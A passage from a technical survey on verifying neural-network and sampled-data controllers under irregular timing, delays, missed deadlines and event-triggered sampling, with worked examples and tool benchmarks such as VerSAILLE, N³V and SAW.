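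The published value of δ comes from a grid of 1,000 timing errors, and Schwarzmann and Lunze acknowledge that the true maximum could lie between grid points. They give a formula that needs no grid but do not apply it to the example. For this plant, the formula raises δ from 0.0283 to about 0.0318. The second controller would then fail the test, with δγ ≈ 1.01, just above the limit of 1. Bounding the change between grid points instead adds only about 0.1% to δ, so the guarantee holds.

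### Neural controllers with irregular samples

A neural network is not a matrix, so M(h) does not exist for a neural controller. The proofs can still use quadratic functions if they replace each neuron with an inequality. Take a neuron that computes m = tanh(z). If z stays between −1 and 1, the output lies between the lines 0.76z and z, which is the same as

(m − 0.76z)(z − m) ≥ 0.

This inequality is quadratic, like V, so a solver can handle both together. It also allows outputs that the neuron never produces, so the proof is valid but conservative. A larger input range makes the inequality looser. For inputs between −3 and 3, the lower line is 0.33z.

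Ma and colleagues use such inequalities for networks without constant terms that control a linear plant. They describe uncertain parts of the plant, such as delays or unmodelled dynamics, with integral quadratic constraints. These constraints are similar inequalities, but they apply to the sum of a quadratic expression over time, so they can describe effects with memory.

The rule for when the network receives a new measurement has two versions. In the event-triggered version, a detector checks at regular intervals how far the state has moved since the last transmission. It sends a new measurement if this change is too large compared with the distance from the target, after allowing for any slack left from earlier checks. In the self-triggered version, each transmission includes a prediction of the state and sets the time of the next transmission, so the plant needs no monitoring in between.

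For both versions, the calculation gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges to its target. This is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, the set of all such states. The ellipsoid must be small enough to keep the inputs of the first layer within the ranges assumed for the neurons. Wider ranges allow a larger ellipsoid but loosen the inequalities, so Ma and colleagues propose trying several widths. Longer intervals between checks save computation but can make the conditions impossible to satisfy.

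The paper looks for the largest ellipsoid by minimising the logarithm of a determinant. This function is concave, although the paper describes the problem as convex, so the solver may stop at a smaller ellipsoid. Any solution that meets the conditions still gives a valid region.

The guarantee covers the sampling sequences that the rule produces, but not cases where a busy network delivers a measurement later than the rule triggers it. It therefore differs from a guarantee for every sequence within a time window.

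### Certificates that hold for any delay

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove stability without any limit on the delay. They consider plants of the form

x′(t) = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + BΦ(Cx(t − τ)),

where Φ is the network and τ is a constant delay. Their method requires a positive system, in which states that start at or above zero never become negative. Quantities such as concentrations or stock levels behave like this.

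They first enclose the whole network between two straight lines, γ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂y, for outputs y = Cx in a given range. The loop is stable for every delay if:

- A₀ has no negative entries off its diagonal, and B and C have no negative entries at all;
- A₁ + Bγ₁C has no negative entries;
- all eigenvalues of A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C have negative real parts.

The example has three states, and y is their sum. If all three states equal 1, the undelayed part of the plant pulls each one down at a rate of 5, while the delayed part pushes it up at a rate of 9, so the plant is unstable without control. For y up to 4.5, the network's output lies between −3y and −2.44y, which reduces the delayed push to between 0 and 1.68. This is weaker than the pull of 5, however old the delayed values are. If the entries of the plant's matrices can also vary by up to 0.5, the pull can fall to 3.5 and the push can rise to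 3.18, but the pull is still slightly stronger.

The calculation only has to check signs and eigenvalues, so it took less than 0.0001 seconds, compared with 2.22 seconds for a method based on integral quadratic constraints. That method had to use a particular delay and time step, and it could not prove stability for a delay of 0.7 seconds with a time step of 0.1 seconds.

These certificates are less useful for sampled controllers than they appear. The theorem assumes a constant delay, but the age of a held command grows until the next one replaces it. More seriously, the example works only because the plant's own delayed push and the network's command have the same delay and largely cancel. In an ordinary control loop only the command is delayed, so A₁ is zero. The second condition then fails if the network pushes against the state, and the third can hold only if the plant is stable without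 a controller.

### When a level set proves safety

A control system can be proved stable and still pass through forbidden states before it converges. Zhang's loop, for example, is stable at a constant sampling period of 0.54 seconds, but it can carry a state far from zero before bringing it back.

A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if some level c meets two conditions. The set of states with V(x) ≤ c must contain every initial state and no forbidden one, and V must never rise above c. The set is then an inductive invariant, and the system is safe for an unlimited time. If the forbidden states are those with aᵀx ≥ b, for a positive b, the ellipsoid avoids them exactly when

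c·aᵀP⁻¹a < b².

The shape of the ellipsoid can cause false alarms. Suppose V = x₁² + 4x₂², and the initial states have x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. The smallest ellipse V ≤ c that contains this rectangle has c = 2 and extends to x₁ = 1.41. If x₁ = 1.3 is forbidden, the proof fails even if the system never reaches that value.

For sampled controllers, the inequality for M(h) is not enough to establish the second condition, because it compares only the states at the samples. Gaukler and colleagues show that the state can grow only by a limited factor between samples. This is enough for convergence, but proving safety requires knowing how far the state goes. A single flowpipe that starts from the whole ellipsoid and covers the longest allowed interval can show this. If it contains no forbidden state, the loop is safe for every allowed sequence, because the state is back in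 the ellipsoid at each sample. The flowpipe never has to pass through a second sample, so the errors that made SpaceEx's sets grow cannot build up.

Ma and colleagues' function likewise only has to decrease from one check to the next. This makes their stability conditions easier to meet, but the state may leave the ellipsoid between checks, so their region of attraction is not necessarily a safe set.

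In Montazeri and Siami's example, the step from stability to safety takes one line. Without uncertainty in the plant, the sum of the three states satisfies

y′(t) ≤ −4y(t) + 1.68y(t − τ).

If y has never exceeded 4.5, it cannot do so now, because at 4.5 its rate of change would be at most −18 + 7.56, which is negative. The argument requires only that the delayed value be at most 4.5, so it works even if the delay varies. It proves that y never passes 4.5, but does not show whether y avoids a forbidden region below that level.

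All of these methods assume a single linear plant, with or without bounded uncertainty, so they are not enough for plants that change mode between samples. If the plant switches from A₁ to A₂ at an unknown time s after a sample, its motion over the interval involves e^(A₂(h−s))e^(A₁s), so P has to work for every possible s as well as every h. Resets must also not increase V.

Convergence is also the wrong goal for some plants. The thermostat keeps switching its heater, so the room never settles at one temperature, and no V can fall at every sample. The range from 17 to 23 °C can still be an inductive invariant, but proving it requires directly checking how far the temperature can move before the controller next acts.

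## Safety proofs from a bound on the time between decisions

The thermostat's safety proof required only a limit of 6.9 minutes on the time between samples, not a flowpipe. Differential dynamic logic (dL) extends this kind of argument to plants that are too complicated to check by hand. Its proofs can hold for an unlimited time, and their only timing assumption is an upper limit T on the interval between decisions.

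### A controller that runs at least every T seconds

dL describes a control system as a short program:

(ctrl; c := 0; {x′ = f(x, u), c′ = 1 & c ≤ T})*

The controller first chooses a command u, and a clock c starts from zero. The plant then follows its differential equation. The evolution may stop at any moment but must stop before the condition after the "&" fails, so it lasts at most T. The star repeats the sequence any number of times. One pass can last 3 ms and the next the full T. The program therefore includes every schedule whose intervals do not exceed T, and the proof does not have to list them.

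The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α. Because the plant may stop at any moment, proving this formula for the loop shows that P holds both at and between decisions. The proof needs an inductive invariant, a property that each pass through the loop preserves. The usual tool is KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a simple example. A car at position p sets its speed v directly, so p′ = v, and it must keep p above zero. The controller may choose any v for which p + Tv > 0, where T is the maximum time between decisions. After a time t ≤ T, the car is at p + tv. This is at least p + Tv if v is negative and at least p otherwise, so it is positive. The condition p > 0 is therefore an inductive invariant.

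A rule like this is a control envelope. It specifies which commands are safe in each state but does not choose among them. A single proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

The limit T is an assumption about the hardware. If a decision comes late, the proof no longer applies, because the program contains no run in which c exceeds T. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a related problem. The formula [α]P covers only runs that pass every test in the program, so a controller model whose test always fails has no complete runs and counts as safe. An envelope should therefore allow at least one command in every state that satisfies the invariant.

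The program sets no lower limit on the intervals. A safety proof does not need one, but a proof that a car eventually reaches its destination does, because it has to rule out Zeno runs. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) uses intervals between T/2 and T for a car that must reach a goal without driving past it.

### How much distance a car needs

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a car that follows another at constant speed. Let d be the distance between them, s the closing speed and B the strongest braking. If the car brakes at once, it needs a distance of s²/(2B). If it coasts until the next decision, it first covers up to sT, so coasting is safe only if

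d > s²/(2B) + sT.

With a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², the first term is 10 m, so the car may coast if the distance is above 15 m for T = 0.5 s, or above 11 m for T = 0.1 s. At smaller distances it must brake immediately.

The term sT is needed because decisions are not synchronised with the moment when braking becomes necessary. A regular controller with the same T needs the same term, so irregular timing increases the required distance only by lengthening the longest interval between decisions. A clock with a period of 100 ms and jitter of ±10 ms can leave 120 ms between decisions, which raises the required distance from 11 to 11.2 m.

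If the closing speed rises during the interval, the price is higher, because the car then also needs more room to brake.

| Longest interval T | Distance needed to coast | Distance needed if the closing speed rises by 2 m/s every second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 17.4 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 25.4 m |

The inductive invariant is 2Bd > s², which means an emergency stop would still succeed. Teuber and colleagues write ≥ instead of >, but a car exactly at that limit would stop with no distance left, which their safety condition forbids.

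Testing only the longest interval can be misleading, as Fiter and colleagues' loop showed, but it is usually enough here because the reserve 2Bd − s² never grows while the car is closing in. The exception is a car that brakes gently and stops closing in before the interval ends. Suppose the closing speed is 1 m/s, the distance is 0.11 m and the car brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.5 s. At the end of the interval, the cars are again 0.11 m apart and separating, so a check at that moment would not detect a problem. But the car needed 0.125 m to stop closing in, so it has already hit the other one. The envelope of Teuber and colleagues contains an extra condition for this case.

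### Replacing the envelope with a network

Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE. It transfers a proof about an envelope to a neural controller in four steps:

1. Prove in dL that the envelope is safe, using an inductive invariant.
2. Derive a formula that states, for each state, which new commands the envelope permits. An existing technique called ModelPlex does this with a proof of correctness.
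3. Check that the network's command satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant.
4. Replace the envelope with the network. The safety guarantee carries over, still for an unlimited time.

The last step requires describing the network in dL, which Teuber and colleagues do with a program that picks arbitrary commands and keeps only those that match the network's output. After step 3, every run of this program from a state in the invariant is also a run of the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof applies to it.

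For the car that sets its own speed, step 3 requires checking that p > 0 implies p + Tv > 0. The two-neuron network from the earlier examples computes v = −p, so the condition becomes p(1 − T) > 0, which holds when T is below 1 second. The network therefore keeps p positive for every schedule whose intervals are no longer than such a T. With intervals longer than 1 second, p can overshoot zero.

Step 3 evaluates the network only once for each state and follows no trajectories, so uncertain sampling times add no branches or clustering error, and T is just a number in the formula.

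A failed check is harder to interpret. It shows that the network can leave the envelope, but the envelope may be stricter than necessary, or the loop may never reach the state where it does so.

### Checking the condition with Mosaic

The formula for the following car contains squares and several alternatives joined by "and" and "or". Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks the problem into pieces that such a verifier can handle:

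1. It adds linear approximations of each nonlinear condition but keeps the original.
2. It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap, each with one linear question about the network.
3. A standard verifier answers each question and lists every region where the network might violate the condition. Within such a region, the network reduces to a single linear formula.
4. A solver for nonlinear arithmetic uses this formula to check the original condition and discard false alarms.

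Suppose B is 100 and the condition is d ≥ s²/200. A crude approximation requires d ≥ 12.5 for closing speeds s up to 50 and d ≥ 50 for speeds from 50 to 100. A state with s = 60 and d = 30 meets the exact condition, which requires only d ≥ 18, but fails the approximate one. The fourth step corrects such errors.

The division into regions also prevents repeated work. Mosaic produced about 19,000 questions for one collision-avoidance network, where splitting up the alternatives naively could have produced 39 trillion.

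In principle, Mosaic always finds the correct answer for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions on bounded ranges. Like Ivanov and colleagues' decidability result, this result covers a single pass through the network, so it applies to whether the network stays within the envelope, not to whether the control loop is safe.

### Three case studies

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic for ReLU networks in a tool called N³V and tried it on a laptop processor.

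| Case | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, four layers of 64 neurons | unsafe | 87 s |
| Same network after retraining | safe except at very small distances | 124 s |
| Aircraft, previous advice "do not climb" | safe | 21 min |
| Aircraft, previous advice "do not descend" | safe | 17 min |
| Aircraft, six other previous advisories | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |
| Zeppelin in gusty wind | unsafe | 4.1 h |

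The cruise control has T = 0.1. N³V found unsafe commands for about 3% of the large network's inputs, and simulations from those regions produced crashes. Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in those regions. After two rounds, the only remaining problem was at distances below 0.08, where a backup controller can brake. The guarantee also requires the distance to stay below 100 and the relative speed to stay between −200 and 200, because the proof discards runs that leave these ranges.

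The aircraft networks advise pilots to climb or descend. Each has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network runs. The verdicts apply when the other aircraft flies level, and they do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". In one counterexample, the network changes an earlier climb advisory to a descend advisory, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. If the other aircraft also climbs or descends, even the two networks that passed in the table have counterexamples.

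The Zeppelin has to avoid obstacles in changing wind. Its controller completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, yet N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The tests used random gusts, which very rarely form the sequences that cause a crash.

### The comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute flowpipes over a limited time, on only 0.009% of the cruise control's states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, the longest interval between two decisions. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict. N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety for all states and unlimited time.

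This entry is slightly too favourable because the retrained network still needs the backup brake. More importantly, N³V started from a proven envelope and invariant, which the other tools did not use, and the 124 seconds exclude the work of finding and proving them. The comparison still shows that adding an invariant can replace a lot of computation.

Teuber and colleagues also tried using NNV to check that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV could not represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out states close to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, NNV then reported even the original network as verified, despite its known counterexamples. Six general-purpose arithmetic solvers returned no verdict on either version of the large network.

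The comparison used tools from a 2022 competition. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of NNV, but its main additions concern other matters, such as video inputs, graph networks and changes to a network's weights.

### When the other car can brake at any time

In that example, the car in front drove at constant speed. In Prebet and colleagues' model of highway driving, it can change its acceleration at any moment, including between the follower's decisions. The follower decides at least once every T seconds, but not necessarily at regular intervals.

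The proof requires that the follower can stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as possible and the follower's brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower can rely on 5 m/s². The follower needs 90 m to stop and the leader 56.25 m, so the distance between them must exceed 33.75 m plus the length of a car. If the follower coasts for up to 0.5 s before braking, it needs another 15 m. This extra distance depends on the follower's full speed, not on the closing speed, which is zero here.

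The leader can act halfway through the follower's interval, so the invariant must hold then too. Prebet and colleagues replace T in the invariant with the time left until the next decision. For a coasting car, the extra 15 m therefore shrinks to 7.5 m after a quarter of a second.

They used the resulting condition to check two networks trained in a common driving simulator. The first check took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions with unsafe commands. Simulations started in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the leader made an emergency stop. Leaders rarely brake hard in the simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond to it.

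For the second network, Prebet and colleagues added emergency stops to the training. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. In some simulated crashes, even immediate braking did not help, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, and they disappeared with a finer one.

The same condition can protect an unsafe network while it runs. A monitor checks each command and replaces any that the envelope forbids. When the leader braked hard, the first network failed to avoid a crash in 99.6% of 1,000 runs that started from states where a crash was avoidable. With the monitor, there were no crashes. The proof applies only if the monitor runs at least every T seconds.

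### Old measurements, late commands and separate clocks

The basic loop assumes that the controller reads the current state and that its command takes effect immediately. A longer program can include delays:

(m := x; c := 0; {plant & c ≤ D}; u := ctrl(m); {plant & c ≤ T})*

Each pass stores a measurement m. The plant continues under the old command for up to D, then the command based on m takes effect, and the next measurement follows within T of the last. A car can therefore travel for up to T + D between a measurement and the first command that responds to the next one. With T = 0.5 s and D = 0.1 s, a car that coasts throughout at a closing speed of 10 m/s needs 16 m, compared with 15 m without the delay. The invariant must also include the old command, which complicates the proof and the condition on the network.

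Another option is to treat an old measurement as an inaccurate one. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reading that is 0.1 s old is wrong by 1 m. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends dL-based verification to bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. The method was developed for rounding errors, so using it for delays would require a separate bound on how far the state can move during the delay.

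When controllers have separate clocks, each can have its own clock variable and limit. Drift then matters only because it lengthens the intervals between decisions. A clock that runs 1% slow makes T about 1% longer. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) provides a logic for systems that run in parallel and exchange messages, including messages that arrive late or not at all.

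### Finding envelopes and joining the proofs

VerSAILLE needs a proven envelope to start and an inductive invariant to limit the states it checks. For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took both from earlier research. *CESAR* (2023) describes a method that computes both for some systems. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point. Braking is always allowed, and the method finds the distance at which accelerating is still safe. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to propose control strategies, which a later step translates into formal constraints.

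VerSAILLE also relies on separate tools for the dL proof and the network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out that only a pen-and-paper argument connects the two results. Their system, Vehicle, lets users state the condition on the network once and exports it to both a network verifier and a theorem prover. The proof still depends on the verifier's answer being correct. Vehicle also cannot yet use verifiers that handle nonlinear conditions, and the cruise control needs such a verifier.

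Their main example is a network that chooses drug doses. They prove that the concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays within the limit. This is sufficient only if the earlier doses have already peaked, so the proof needs a minimum interval between doses instead of a maximum. With the published parameters, a dose peaks after about 0.25 time units and doses are 2 time units apart. The theorem assumes regular doses, but the same argument appears to work for irregular ones if no interval is shorter than the time a dose takes to peak.

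## Controllers with different rates, skipped updates or event-driven sampling

The proofs in the previous section use only an upper limit on the time between decisions, but engineers often know more about the timing. Two controllers may run at different but fixed rates, or a scheduler may guarantee a limit on how many updates it drops in a row. A sensor may send a reading only when the plant has changed enough to matter. A verification method can use this knowledge to exclude timing sequences that cannot occur.

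### Two rates on one clock

Suppose a neural network reads a robot's position every 50 ms and sets a target speed. A simpler controller compares the target with the actual speed every 20 ms and sets the motor command. If both use the same clock and start together, their joint schedule repeats every 100 ms, a period called the hyperperiod. In each hyperperiod, the fast controller acts at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 ms and the network at 0 and 50 ms, so there are six distinct update times.

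The lockstep methods need little change to handle controllers with different rates. The tool holds two values, the target and the motor command, and at each update time replaces whichever is due. If the whole loop is linear, the usual eigenvalue test for stability applies to the product of the six steps' matrices. *Controllability of Multilayer Networked Sampled-data Systems* (2022) uses the same idea for periods h and lh, where l is a whole number, and rewrites the two-rate system as a single system with interval lh.

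A small change in one period can make the hyperperiod much longer. With periods of 20 and 51 ms, the schedule repeats only every 1,020 ms and has 70 distinct update times.

### When the clocks drift apart

If each controller has its own clock and the clocks differ by 100 parts per million, the two schedules shift against each other by 0.01 ms per hyperperiod, or 10 ms in 100 seconds. Since 10 ms is the largest time that divides both periods, a shift of that size covers every possible alignment of the two schedules.

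The shift changes how old the network's position reading can become. On a shared clock, if the network acts first whenever both are due, the reading from 0 ms influences the motor until 60 ms, when the fast controller picks up the target that the network computed at 50 ms. If the network's clock runs slightly fast, the reading's maximum age rises from 60 to almost 70 ms over 100 seconds, drops back to 60 ms and starts to rise again. A one-second test or an analysis of the original hyperperiod would show almost none of this.

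A tool can cover every alignment by letting the offset between the schedules take any value from 0 to 10 ms. The offset also changes during a run, so the simplest sound model lets it take a new value in every hyperperiod. This treats the network's updates as events in a time window, which reduces precision. The model also includes sudden changes of offset that real clocks never produce.

Engineers can instead synchronise the clocks, which eventually leaves only jitter. Seshia, Qadeer and colleagues point out in *Approximate Synchrony* that synchronisation protocols take some time to bring clocks together, and then keep them together only within a certain tolerance.

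### Limiting how often one controller acts between two actions of another

Aircraft often carry two flight guidance computers, but only the one on the pilot's side is active. Baudart, Bourke and Pouzet (2016), in *Soundness of the Quasi-Synchronous Abstraction*, use this example to introduce a model for computers that run at nearly the same rate without a common clock. The model's central rule is that no process acts more than twice between two successive actions of another. The rule comes from the computer scientist Paul Caspi, who studied such systems as a consultant to Airbus.

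This quasi-synchronous model does not represent real time. A scheduler activates the processes in any order that obeys the rule, and a message sent in one step arrives in the next. A model checker, a program that explores all possible sequences of steps, can then test the software.

For controllers with different rates, Baudart and colleagues replace "twice" with a number n. One controller can act at most n times between two messages from another if

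n·T_A + τ_min ≥ T_B + τ_max,

where T_A is the first controller's shortest interval, T_B is the other's longest, and τ_min and τ_max are the shortest and longest message delays. For intervals of 20 and 50 ms, n = 3 works if the message delays vary by no more than 10 ms. A clock difference of 100 parts per million reduces this limit by only about 0.01 ms, and the rule then holds for every alignment of the schedules.

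The rule permits three fast updates in every network interval, and therefore nine in 150 ms, but a controller with a period of 20 ms can act at most eight times in that span. Allowing the extra update only makes a proof harder to find. More seriously, the model can also leave out real behaviour when three or more processes exchange messages.

Suppose the robot's sensor is a separate process that sends readings to both the network and the fast controller, and every message takes 1 ms. The sensor sends a reading at time 0, the network runs at 0.6 ms and the fast controller runs at 1.2 ms. The fast controller has the sensor's reading when it runs, so the model must place the controller in a later step than the sensor. The network runs before the reading arrives, so it cannot be in a later step than the sensor. The fast controller runs before the network's new target arrives, so it cannot be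 in a later step than the network. No sequence of steps meets all three conditions, so a model checker would never examine this case.

Baudart and colleagues prove exactly when the model is sound. Two processes may exchange messages in both directions if no message takes longer than half the shortest interval between actions, which is 10 ms for the robot. In a feedback loop through five processes, messages may take at most a fifth of that interval. If messages can travel between two processes by two routes, as they do from the sensor to the fast controller, the model is sound only if messages are instantaneous or both routes have the same number of links and identical, constant delays. In all other cases, the engineer has to model the message links explicitly, which adds variables.

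These theorems apply to software whose behaviour does not depend on real time. In a control loop, however, the plant's state depends on how long each command is applied, so the robot moves further if the same command lasts ten milliseconds longer. The quasi-synchronous rule can therefore limit the update orders that a reachability tool has to consider, but the tool still needs the time between updates.

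### Skipped updates

A control computation sometimes misses its deadline. A weakly-hard constraint limits how often this may happen, usually to at most m misses in any k consecutive periods. Engineers may also allow misses on purpose. In *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the processor time this frees to run techniques that protect a computer against hardware faults. They identify constraints that guarantee stability, but rely on simulation to check which patterns of misses a particular design produces.

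A loop that is stable with frequent misses can become unstable with fewer. Suppose Zhang's loop, from the section on varying sampling times, samples every 0.18 seconds and holds the previous command after a miss. If it misses two updates out of every three, the interval is always 0.54 seconds and the loop is stable. If it misses two successive updates out of every four, the intervals alternate between 0.18 and 0.54 seconds and the loop is unstable. A proof therefore has to cover every pattern that the constraint allows, not just the one with the most misses.

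A finite automaton can generate these patterns. The simplest version stores the outcomes of the last k − 1 periods and excludes any miss that would exceed the limit. It has 11 states for a limit of two misses in five periods and 4,951 for two in a hundred. If the constraint only limits consecutive misses to three, four states are enough, because the automaton needs to count only the misses since the last success.

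Attaching the plant's motion over one period to each transition joins this automaton to the plant. The plant receives a new command after a success; after a miss it receives either zero or the previous command, depending on the design. The design must also specify whether the computer abandons a late computation or finishes it. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) points out that some earlier stability results for lost network messages do not apply to computations that finish late. The combined model is a hybrid automaton whose jumps all happen at known times, so the only uncertainty is which jump occurs.

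For linear loops, *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) avoids tracking sets of states by replacing the loop with a one-dimensional bound that shrinks after a success and may grow after a miss. Gaukler's thesis does much the same for well-timed and badly timed periods.

### Safety despite missed deadlines

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *SAW*, describe a tool that proves safety for an unlimited time, including for nonlinear plants. It works as follows:

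1. Divide the safe region into cells.
2. For each cell, use Flow* to compute where the plant can be one period later, once with a successful update and once with a miss.
3. Follow these results for k periods along every pattern with at most m misses, and discard each cell from which the plant could leave the safe region.
4. Discard any cell that could lead to a discarded cell k periods later, and repeat until nothing changes.

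The remaining cells are safe starting points. SAW restarts the count of misses after every k periods so that it does not have to store the exact pattern, but this makes the analysis stricter than necessary. With two misses allowed in five periods, SAW includes four misses in a row, two at the end of one block and two at the start of the next, although the constraint forbids this.

SAW proved the given starting region safe in all six benchmarks:

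| Plant | Allowed misses | Divisions per variable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two variables | 2 in 5 | 50 | 73 s |
| Linear, two variables | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10 s |
| Linear, two variables | 2 in 10 | 100 | 183 s |
| Nonlinear, one variable | 2 in 100 | 30 | 81 s |
| Nonlinear, one variable | 1 in 5 | 100 | 5 s |
| Nonlinear, two variables | 2 in 15 | 50 | 751 s |

An earlier method by some of the same researchers proved none of the six. It requires the loop to converge exponentially when there are no misses, and the fifth plant's loop does not. When the state of that plant is small, it moves away from zero, so the loop is not stable, but SAW still proves it safe by showing that the state stays within ±2 from any starting value between −1.56 and 1.32.

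The grid limits the method to small plants. The third benchmark fails with 15 divisions per variable, and a plant with six variables would need more than 15 billion cells at 50 divisions each. SAW also assumes a zero command after a miss, so its results do not apply to actuators that hold the previous command. None of the benchmarks has a neural controller, but an extension to small neural systems looks feasible because SAW needs only the states reachable in one period from each cell, and the lockstep tools can compute these for a neural network.

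Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) later analysed linear loops with both kinds of actuator. In *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, they calculate an upper bound on how far a system with missed deadlines can stray from its ideal path. The system is safe if this bound is smaller than the distance from that path to the nearest obstacle.

Over 150 periods, each with a success or a miss, there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ patterns. The most successful of the three algorithms follows every allowed pattern for a few periods, encloses the resulting states in boxes and continues from those boxes. It keeps a separate box for each state of the automaton, which preserves the information about how many misses have just occurred. The table gives its results for up to three consecutive misses when the actuator holds the previous command and the computer abandons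 late computations.

| Plant | Periods between boxes | Bound on deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical network | 4 | 1.90 | 0.7 s |
| Electric steering | 11 | 12.37 | 31 s |
| Aircraft pitch | 19 | 82.37 | 528 s |
| Model racing car | 20 | 6.01 | 1,569 s |

Enclosing the states in boxes more often is faster, but the boxes can then grow without limit, as SpaceEx's sets did in Gaukler and Ulbrich's benchmark. This algorithm found a bound in 11 of the 16 combinations of four plants and four ways of handling a miss, and ran out of time in the other five. A simpler algorithm, which ignores the automaton and lets every entry of the plant's matrix vary independently, found a bound in only one.

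For the aircraft, sending a zero command after a miss nearly doubled the bound, to 161.64. Both figures are upper limits, and the true deviations may be closer together, so this does not prove that holding is better. The bounds apply only at the sampling instants and only for 150 periods, so they are weaker guarantees than those SAW gives for its smaller plants.

### Sampling when something changes

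In event-driven sampling, a common trigger condition compares the change since the last measurement xₖ with the current state:

|x(t) − xₖ| ≥ σ|x(t)|.

For the plant x′ = u with the controller u = −x, σ = 0.25 and a last measurement of 1, the state falls as 1 − t. The trigger fires after 0.2 seconds, when the state is 0.8 and has changed by 0.2. The rate of change and the trigger threshold both scale with the state, so every later interval is also 0.2 seconds.

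A small disturbance can break this regularity. Suppose the plant is x′ = u + 0.1 and the last measurement was exactly zero. The command is then zero and the state becomes 0.1t. The change since the last measurement equals the state itself, so it exceeds a quarter of the state as soon as t > 0, and the next sample is due immediately. No computer can sample that fast, and a reachability tool might encounter a Zeno run, as with the bouncing ball. An event-driven controller therefore needs a guaranteed minimum time between events.

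One way to guarantee a minimum time between updates is to add a constant ε to the threshold. If the state moves at speed M at most, it needs at least ε/M seconds to change by ε. *Greedy Synthesis of Event- and Self-Triggered Controls with Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function* (2023) proves a similar limit for a controller that has to be both stable and safe. It calculates a minimum time for each requirement and uses the smaller one. A larger ε in the safety condition can lengthen the interval, but the controller then generally reacts later.

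A minimum for each device does not give a minimum for the whole loop. In *On the stability of event-based control with neuronal dynamics* (2025), the controller consists of units that behave like simple nerve cells. Each unit adds up its input g, loses some of the total at a rate λ, and sends a pulse when the total reaches a threshold θ. If g never exceeds g₊, the time between two pulses from the same unit is at least

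−(1/λ)·ln(1 − θλ/g₊).

With λ = 1 per second, θ = 1 and g₊ = 10 per second, this is 0.105 seconds. But two units can fire at almost the same moment, in either order. Fifty units could produce fifty pulses within a millisecond, and each would then have to wait before firing again. This wait excludes Zeno runs, but an analysis still has to deal with many possible firing orders.

The same issue arises in groups of vehicles or robots when each one decides when to broadcast its state. *Robust Dynamic Event-Triggered Coordination With a Designable Minimum Inter-Event Time* (2019) presents a method that lets the designer choose a guaranteed minimum time between each member's broadcasts, which helps if its radio or processor cannot handle shorter intervals. The controllers in the paper are not neural networks.

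### Event triggers for neural controllers

*Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling* (2025) corrects a neural network's commands instead of verifying the network. It uses a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and requires V to fall at a rate at least equal to its current value. If the network's controller doesn't meet this condition, a projection moves the controller into the set of controllers that do. For the plant x′ = u with V = x², the condition at x = 1 is u ≤ −0.5, so the projection changes an output of −0.3 to −0.5.

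If the trigger is suitable, the theorem guarantees exponential convergence and a positive minimum time between events, but it does not cover safety. The minimum time depends on how sharply the controller responds to changes in the state, so training can lengthen it by keeping the controller's Lipschitz constant small.

Ma and colleagues avoid the problem of immediate triggers by checking the condition only at clock ticks. They simulated their method on an inverted pendulum half a metre long, with a network of two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The clock ticked every 10 ms and each run lasted 8 seconds.

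| Time between checks | Checks | Measurements sent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 800 | 739 |
| 20 ms | 400 | 351 |
| 30 ms | 267 | 242 |
| 40 ms | 200 | 179 |

Ma and colleagues report that checking every 40 ms saves 78% of the transmissions, compared with sending a measurement at every tick. Most of this saving comes from checking less often. An ordinary controller with a 40 ms period would send 200 measurements, and the trigger saves only about a tenth of those. Longer gaps between checks also reduced the set of starting states for which the method proves convergence.

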